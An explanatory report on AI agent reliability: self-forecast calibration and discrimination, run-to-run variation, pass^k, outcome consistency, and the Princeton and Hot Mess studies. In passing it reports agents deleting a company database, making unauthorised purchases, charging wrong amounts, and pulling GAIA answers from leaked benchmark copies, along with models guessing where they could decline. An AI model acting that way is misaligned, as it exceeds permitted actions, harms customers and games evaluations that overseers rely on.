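Such mistakes also distort what users learn about an agent's reliability. If an agent does 80 out of 100 jobs correctly and the user misses 40% of its errors, the user will count 88 successes. Even a user who misses only 10% of the errors will count 82. More experience does not correct the estimate, because the user keeps missing errors at the same rate. The participants were checking short answers, and errors are probably harder to find in a long report or a large software change.

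### When a better version makes the team worse

A user's knowledge of where an agent fails can become outdated when the developer updates the agent. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate but make the person and the system perform worse as a team. This happens when the new version makes mistakes on tasks where the user has learned to trust the system. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods did not prevent such mistakes, and proposed penalising new errors during training.

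The office example from the first section shows how large the loss can be. The agent failed on ten of 100 jobs, all involving scanned invoices. The person withheld those ten and scored +90, counting 1 for a success and −20 for an unnoticed failure. Suppose an update lets the agent read the invoices but makes it fail on five of the other jobs, with no visible pattern. Its success rate rises from 90% to 95%. If the person keeps withholding the invoices, the score falls to −15, from 85 successes and five failures. Delegating the invoices as well would raise it only to −5.

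Vafa and colleagues give a similar example with two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user gives the weaker model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. After seeing the stronger model solve multivariable problems, the user assumes it can do all mathematics. If the user then gives it equal numbers of all three types of problem, it gets only two thirds right.

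They also prove that this reversal is possible whenever one model answers everything the other can and neither gets everything right or everything wrong. Some choice of questions will always give the stronger model a lower success rate. The proof doesn't show that people's actual choices often have this effect, which experiments would have to test.

### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts expressed as probabilities need to be checked separately for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If it is good, about 80% of the jobs rated at 80% succeed. Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues score agents on both.

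The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. To measure calibration, researchers often group forecasts with similar values and compare each group's average forecast with its success rate. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

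Consider two invented models, each of which will succeed at 60 jobs out of 100:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the 60 jobs that succeed | 60% | 90% |
| Forecast for the 40 jobs that fail | 60% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.262 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing jobs, because it gives every job the same score. Model B is badly overconfident and has a worse Brier score, but a person who has seen its record can delegate the jobs it rates at 90%, skip those it rates at 80%, and get 60 successes with no failures.

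Anyone with enough past results can correct Model B's forecasts by reading 90% as certain success and 80% as certain failure. No such correction would help with Model A. *Last Step Matters* (2026) notes that AUROC depends only on how the forecasts rank the jobs, so adjusting the numbers without changing their order doesn't change the AUROC. Poor discrimination is therefore harder to fix than poor calibration.

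Some real agents resemble Model A. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent with no special training reported exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test.

### Asking the model before it starts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off extended reasoning so that models could not solve a task before giving a forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by their likelihood of success. Newer and larger models were not generally better forecasters, although stronger Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones.

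The researchers then tested whether models could learn from failure. They offered each model nine jobs in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. Each model could solve about half of the jobs, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per job offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious, accepting about half of the jobs by the fifth offer. Its profits rose even though it did not get better at ranking the jobs by how likely it was to succeed. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. The models' choices were mostly reasonable given their own forecasts, so the losses came from overly optimistic forecasts.

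Longer work is harder to forecast. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 software tasks that required changes to about four files on average. Before an agent started a task, a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent read the task and the existing code but could not run or change anything.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
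|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |

Gemini's advance forecasts averaged 99%, so they could barely distinguish one task from another. With only 100 tasks, the AUROC figures are imprecise, and even Claude's advance score of 0.64 could be due to chance. Asking several models did not solve the problem, because the three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed for 87% of the tasks but were right about only 13% of those.

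Reviewing the finished work did not improve the forecasts either. In one task, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible solution, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that work that looks coherent distracts the reviewer from what made the task hard.

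Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, a simple statistical adjustment of the original forecasts reduced the error further, to 0.01. Neither method made GPT better at telling good solutions from bad ones. A manager could learn from the adjusted forecasts that about a third of the solutions work, but would still have little idea which ones to check.

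Forecasts made partway through a job have similar problems. In *Last Step Matters*, agents halfway through long tasks were on average 77% confident of success, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell, but by more on successful attempts (46 percentage points on average) than on failures (38 points).

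Overconfidence was still common among models in late 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports models' forecasts of their own success on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. On one benchmark, the average forecast was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, and 38 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, all the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

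### Forecasting research mathematics

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested self-forecasting on problems that nobody had solved. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, choosing only those it believed it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a forecast for each conjecture, then spent almost three weeks working on them with web search, calculation tools and parallel copies of itself.

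The researchers excluded eight problems that turned out to be solved already and five with faulty statements. The average forecast for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved only nine.

| Model's forecast | Number of conjectures | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 1 | 0% |

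The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Forecasting the overall success rate of 10.3% for every problem would have scored 0.093. But the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, so they were still useful for choosing which problems to try first. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%).

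This advantage is based on only nine successes, some of which used related arguments, so it could be considerably larger or smaller on another set of problems. The way the model chose the problems may also exaggerate its overconfidence. If its estimates contain random errors, a list of the problems with high estimates will include many on which it happened to be too optimistic. But Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model was overconfident partly because it often reduced a conjecture to a simpler statement and then treated the proof as nearly complete. On the problem it rated at 90%, it could not prove the inequalities that remained.

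Training can make an agent better at predicting its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, researchers trained an agent to match its confidence to the outcomes of its attempts. Its AUROC at the first step rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, depending on the method. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it could do, but still could not tell whether its first action on a given task was a good one. Predictors can also use an agent's internal activity, and in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) these gave the best results in all nine settings tested. They appear to need data from the attempt itself, so they could help someone decide which finished jobs to check but not which jobs to delegate.

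### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A model also makes a rough forecast of its own success when it chooses between answering a question and admitting that it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

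The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly. A rate of 60% would mean that, of the remaining questions, the model answered 60% wrongly and gave a partial answer or declined on the other 40%. It would not mean that 60% of all its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis reports a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still give mostly correct answers. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort answered 79% of the questions correctly and had the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be 12/21, or about 57%, but only about 13% of the answers it gave (12 of 91) would be wrong. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and one that got 20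 of 100 questions right, got eight wrong and declined 72 would have a rate of only 10%, even though 29% of its answers would be wrong.

The rate is therefore most useful alongside accuracy. It shows how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, but a user who has just received an answer needs to know how often such answers are right. Hallucination rates from different sources may not be comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for its model Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% within about three hours. OpenAI measured this rate in its own evaluation, not with the Artificial Analysis test.

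Models may guess partly because most tests reward guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score, while "I don't know" earns nothing. In delegated work, a customer could receive the wrong figure because of the same kind of guess.

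### Predicting success from the demands of a task

A separate predictor does not need to rely on the model's own estimate of whether it will succeed. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) presents ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method for building such a predictor. The method has four steps.

The researchers wrote 18 rubrics for scoring a task, each covering one demand the task can make. Eleven concern general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how much work it bundles together. Scores run from 0 to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could meet a level-3 demand, and about one in 10,000 could meet a level-5 demand. A puzzle that asks what follows from four statements such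 as "all A are B" and "some B are C" might score 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its scores agreed well with those of five human judges on a sample. Another score measures how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by chance.

**Testing the model.** The researchers gave the same questions to 15 language models and recorded which ones each model answered correctly.

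For each of the 18 demands, the researchers plotted a model's success rate against the level of that demand, using only questions on which no other demand was higher, and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. A person can compare the resulting profile of 18 abilities with the demands of a new task.

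One small DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical school maths problem in GSM8K demands only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, and the model solved 90.5% of them. It solved 13.3% of a set of Olympiad-style questions, which demand levels of about 4 or 5. An overall score for "mathematical reasoning" would not have shown this difference.

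**Predicting success.** The main predictor is a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees. It does not use the fitted profile. Each model has its own forest, trained to predict that model's successes and failures from each question's 18 demand scores and guessing score. Given the scores of a new question, the forest estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly, without running the model.

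Zhou and colleagues compared it with a version of LLaMA that they had trained to predict success directly from the text of the question, and with a forest that used a numerical summary of the words. The table's averages across the 15 models give more weight to the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | AUROC with demand scores | Calibration error with demand scores | AUROC with trained LLaMA |
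|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | About the same |
| Tasks absent from the training data | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks absent from the training data | 0.75 | 0.04 | Below 0.75 |

The word-based forest reached an AUROC of only 0.74 on unfamiliar tasks. Forecasting each model's average success rate would give an AUROC of 0.5 on all tasks, because every question would get the same number. On familiar tasks, the demand scores had two advantages over LLaMA, better calibration and shorter training. LLaMA had a calibration error of 0.04 and took about 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, whereas each forest took a few seconds on a laptop chip once GPT-4o had scored the questions. On unfamiliar tasks, the demand scores also ranked the questions better than LLaMA did.

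Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks. If so, it means that when a question GPT-4o got right was paired with one it got wrong, the first had the higher predicted chance of success in 88% of pairs, not that 88% of individual predictions were correct. The result for unfamiliar benchmarks was lower.

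These scores are higher than the 0.53 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found when coding models forecast their own success, but the comparison is not fair because tasks are easier to rank when they differ greatly in difficulty. ADeLe's questions range from simple date calculations to Olympiad mathematics, while the software tasks all came from one demanding benchmark. Researchers would have to test both forecasters on the same tasks to find out which is better.

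ADeLe also needs a record of the model's results. After an update, someone has to run the new version on the questions and train a new random forest, although the demand scores can stay the same. Few of the study's questions were hard enough to show where its strongest models fail. Those models, such as OpenAI's o1, date from 2024, and newer ones would need harder questions.

Zhou and colleagues did not test ADeLe on agents or long tasks in their *Nature* study, leaving both to future work. They chose text questions with one clearly correct answer, left out tasks that require long responses, and removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two AI graders did not clearly agree on them. Much delegated work would not have met these conditions. An agent's task may also change during the work. A request to update a spreadsheet looks easy until the agent finds that two source files contradict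 each other, and a predictor that scored only the original request would have missed this harder part of the task.

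## Different results from the same task

An agent that has completed a task once may fail at the same task the next time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a test in which every agent attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of its runs. It succeeded all 20 times on only 44 tasks and failed all 20 times on 77. Its results varied on the other 386, about three quarters of the total. Someone who saw one run of those tasks could easily have mispredicted the next.

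### Why two runs differ

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

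In practice the answers still vary, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0 on a computer, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens has the higher probability.

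Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same every time, but then 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers fixed the order of the additions in the model's calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this fix took 42 seconds on a task that normally took 26. A company that runs its own model can therefore remove this source of variation if it accepts slower answers, but a customer of an online service usually can't.

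An agent's results also depend on things outside the model, such as which pages a web search returns or whether a service cuts off a long job. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) used the ordinary websites of 12 chatbots to have each one extract eight details about each of 60 exam questions from a document, three times. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 each produced two perfect tables and failed completely on the third run. GLM-5.1 refused to read the file, and Kimi K2.6 reached its platform's limit on tool use, which no change to the prompt could have prevented. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a chatbot can fail at a task it has already done perfectly.

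Small differences can grow during an agent's work because each step becomes part of the input to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one task, a Qwen model at temperature 0 had to add a feature to Django, a tool for building websites. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

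Many early differences are probably harmless, since two runs can describe the same plan in different words. The Django case shows that an early difference can decide the outcome, but it doesn't show how often this happens. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) suggests that the risk is greater in jobs with more decisions. Its results varied most on complex jobs involving several applications. On one expense-claim task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

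Setting the temperature to 0 does not reliably make results consistent. Bjarnason and colleagues found that success rates still varied between runs, and one agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Even a perfectly deterministic agent would be guaranteed to repeat its result, including a failure, only when given exactly the same input. A slightly different request might still lead to a different result.

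### Success at least once and success every time

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its runs are independent. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that all k runs succeed, called pass^k, is

pᵏ

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each of five independent attempts, it has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@5) but only a 59% chance of succeeding every time (pass^5). Pass@k matters when someone can recognise a good result and discard the others, as with a proof that a program can check, while pass^k matters when an agent does the same job every morning and nobody looks at the result.

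Real tasks have different success rates, so researchers work out both figures for each task and then take the average. If c of m runs succeeded, they consider every possible group of k runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If nine of ten runs succeeded, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 126 of them leave out the failure, so pass^5 is 50%. Putting 0.9 into the earlier formula would give 59%, but that method tends to overestimate when there are few runs.

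Agents differ greatly on these measures. GPT-6 Astra was steady in *cua-speedrun* (2026), where it attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It succeeded every time on 42 tasks, four times out of five on two, and never on six. The table compares these results with those of GPT-5.2 on the business tasks and of two of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents.

| Agent and tasks | Runs per group (k) | Success in a single run | At least one success | Success every time |
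|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, software repair | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, software repair | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.2, business tasks | 20 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 8.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, computer use | 5 | 87.2% | 88% | 84% |

If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on every run, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five runs and only 0.5% all five times. The real figures are much closer together because it almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. Earlier runs of a task therefore help predict the next run, but not with certainty.

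The best agent depends on whether someone can check the results and try again. On the business tasks, Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20 (the chance of at least one success in 20 runs), at 93.9%, but its estimated pass^20 (the chance that all 20 runs succeed) was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for success in a single run but second on pass^20.

An agent can get the same average score twice while succeeding at different tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% both times it attempted a set of 278 tasks, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. The average itself can also change by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an unchanged agent's score on all 500 software tasks could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. They calculate that researchers would typically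 need about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement reliably.

### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency measures how far repeated runs of the same task all succeed or all fail. Rabanser and colleagues define it as

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and p is the agent's observed success rate on each one. A task contributes 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if exactly half succeed. At a success rate of 90%, it contributes 0.64.

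Two agents with the same average success rate can be at opposite ends of this scale:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on half of the tasks | 100% | 50% |
| Success rate on the other half | 0% | 50% |
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in five runs | 50% | 96.9% |
| Success in all five runs | 50% | 3.1% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |

Agent A's errors are consistent from run to run, while Agent B's vary. An agent that failed every task on every run would also score 1, so the measure alone doesn't indicate quality. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes results for 15 agents, the least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80.

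Consistency (C) limits how well anyone can forecast a run. Even a forecaster who knew the agent's exact success rate, p, on every task would have an expected Brier score of (1 − C)/4, because chance contributes p(1 − p) to the expected score and (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). With a consistency of 0.8, the score is 0.05. For Agent A it is 0, but only if the forecaster knows which half of the tasks the agent can do. A consistent agent is therefore easy to forecast on jobs it has done before, but may be hard to forecast on a new one.

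### The Princeton study

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in Rabanser and colleagues' study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They were responding to incidents such as one agent deleting a company's database and another making an unauthorised purchase. They took their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance.

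| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and tool use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
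| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool details change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence separates successes from failures |
| | Brier score | Overall accuracy of the stated confidence |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent stays within set rules |
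| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. The other was τ-bench, in which the agent handles airline customers' requests. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

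Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model supported it. The researchers also tested each agent with five rewordings of every request, with simulated tool failures, and with changes such as new date formats and renamed data fields. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the records of the runs and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

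Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in different orders. Their costs also varied considerably, especially on GAIA.

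Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. Part of the explanation may be that a weak model scores well on outcome consistency if it fails the same tasks every time.

Calibration clearly improved in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Recent models broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

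In late November 2026, the tracker still covered the same 15 models and did not include newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy among the 15 ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most reliable agents were mostly also among the most accurate, so accuracy and reliability are related even though they have improved at different speeds.

Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. These figures are probably a little high, because five runs can agree by luck. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but its average score from five runs would be 0.2. Correcting for this would lower the range to about 0.44 to 0.84. Repeating the measurement can also give a different result. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one Claude Sonnet agent's scores varied between runs on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In a repeat test of 50 of those tasks with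 the same settings, its scores varied on 46.0%.

Older accounts of the Princeton study give lower consistency scores. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the study's first version, reported a range of 30% to 75%. The formula in that version mistakenly scored a task 0 unless all five runs had the same outcome. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the final version uses the corrected formula.

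### Faults and rewording

Agents in the Princeton study handled technical faults well but were more sensitive to wording. On the tracker, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for robustness to faults, meaning they kept nearly all of their normal accuracy. Only two score that high for robustness to rewording, where scores range from 0.76 to 0.96.

However, the fault test may have been quite easy. The testing software introduced a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, into 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive attempts. All three attempts would fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would have seen a fault in only about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues say that their tests cover only some of the disruptions agents face in practice.

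For the rewording test, GPT-4o rewrote each request as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, missing words and small mistakes, but kept all the original information. Most leading models handled this well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline request leads to only a few valid actions, however the customer words it, while on GAIA a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to run a different web search, and the error can grow from there. Some rewritten requests may also have been less clear than the originals, which would make the agents look more sensitive to wording than they are.

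In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on simple instructions that a program can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. They made ten related prompts for each of 541 test cases. Some prompts reworded the instruction, some added a harmless extra requirement, and others changed a detail, for example by asking for around 450 words. A model passed a case only if it followed all ten prompts.

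GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original instructions but passed only about 78% of cases when it had to succeed on all ten versions of a prompt. It was the most reliable model, and the weakest fell by 61.8% relative to its original score. Some of the drop in scores would occur even if wording had no effect, because a model that makes occasional mistakes is less likely to succeed ten times than once. If its errors were independent, a model that was right 95.9% of the time would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its mistakes were concentrated in certain cases. Comparing ten different prompts with ten repeats of the same one would help separate the effect of wording from other errors.

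The stricter rule changed the ranking, however. Gemma-3-IT-27B came 17th on the original instructions and seventh when it had to follow all ten. Someone who chooses a model by its score on one fixed set of prompts might therefore pick one that performs worse on the prompts people actually write.

### Limits of the study

Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, a small sample of the work people delegate, and these included only 26 customer-service tasks. They also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and another might give different results. GPT-4o may have made mistakes when it judged safety, and the choice of measures was partly subjective. Setting the temperature to 0 may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give their best accuracy.

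While checking their software, the researchers also found that agents could reach the correct GAIA answers in a task file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. They fixed the file and blocked common sites for the final version.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Reliability is worth measuring separately because agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are, like the two office agents in the first section. One objection is that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can correctly state 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

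By the consistency formula, the objection holds only when accuracy is very high. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so measuring it separately is very informative. At 99%, it must be at least 0.96, so a separate measurement adds little.

GPT-6 Astra's results show both consistency and variation between runs of the same task. Its record on the 50 computer-use tasks gives an outcome consistency of about 0.97, so someone who had seen one run of a task could usually predict the result of the next. On the business tasks, it succeeded in 58.3% of single runs, but its estimated chance of succeeding in all of 20 runs of the same task (pass^20) was 46.9%.

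In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues also consider whether people could tolerate an agent that fails unpredictably but only 1% of the time. They think that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. For an agent that does 1,000 jobs a day, 99% accuracy means about ten failures a day, 99.9% means one a day, and 99.999% means one every 100 days. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach the accuracy needed. They expect progress to slow because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, though they acknowledge that the current trend, extended in a straight line, would reach perfect reliability within about three years.

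## Whether errors are random or consistent

Two agents that each fail one job in ten can fail in different ways, one consistently and the other at random. Suppose one agent fills in expense forms and always swaps the day and the month in American dates. Running it again produces the same mistake, but after a few forms the person using it can spot the pattern and correct it. Another agent occasionally miscopies a digit, a different one each time. The person can't predict where the next error will be, but can run the agent three times and keep the figures that most runs agree on.

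Outcome consistency doesn't fully separate random errors from consistent ones, because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score even if each run produces a different wrong result.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians split a system's average squared error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the answers and their average. Suppose an invoice comes to €100 and an agent reads it three times. Readings of 108, 110 and 112 average 110, so the squared bias is 100 and the variance is about 2.7. Readings of 90, 100 and 110 have no bias and a variance of about 66.7.

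Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

It is about 3% for the first set of readings and 100% for the second. Textbooks usually apply the split to a model retrained many times, but here the same model repeats the task.

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can write each answer as a list of probabilities, one per option, and add up the squared differences from the right answer. The error is 0 if all the probability is on the right option and 2 if it is all on one wrong option. Suppose three models each answer ten four-option questions many times, and all three are right 60% of the time.

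| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of answers | Always right on six questions, always the same wrong option on the other four | On every question, right 60% of the time and one particular wrong option 40% | On every question, right 60% of the time and otherwise any of the three wrong options |
| Average error | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Squared bias | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
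| Error-incoherence | 0% | 60% | 73% |
| Accuracy of the most common answer over many runs | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Asking Model A the same question again doesn't help, but someone who knows its record can avoid the four questions it gets wrong. With Models B and C, taking the most common of many answers to each question gives a perfect score, but nobody can tell beforehand which single answer will be wrong.

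Error-incoherence is not a pure measure of randomness. A model that guessed evenly among four options would score only 50%, because its average answer would also be far from the right one. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version of the split based on log loss, and with their correction for zero probabilities the same guesser would score about 93%. The score therefore depends heavily on the scoring rule. The trends are more informative than any single value because they were similar under both rules.

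### The Hot Mess study

The study came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic. Its title refers to co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's idea that more intelligent entities act less as if they had a single goal and more like a "hot mess". In an earlier survey, he asked one group of people to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group to rank them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But only 11 people did the ranking, and the survey measured their impressions rather than the entities' behaviour.

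For the new study, researchers tested the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models in summer 2025, with at least 30 samples for each question.

| Task | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and general knowledge questions (MMLU) | The model's answers or stated probabilities with the right option |
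| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | The tests that the repaired program passed with a full set of passes |
| Safety questions, for example about being disconnected | The chosen option with the one labelled safe, or free-text answers with one another |
| Small networks that imitate an optimiser | The network's final position with the lowest point of a mathematical surface |

For the science and knowledge questions, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt, taking three samples with each of ten sets of examples. Some of the variance they measured therefore comes from the prompt rather than from randomness in the model.

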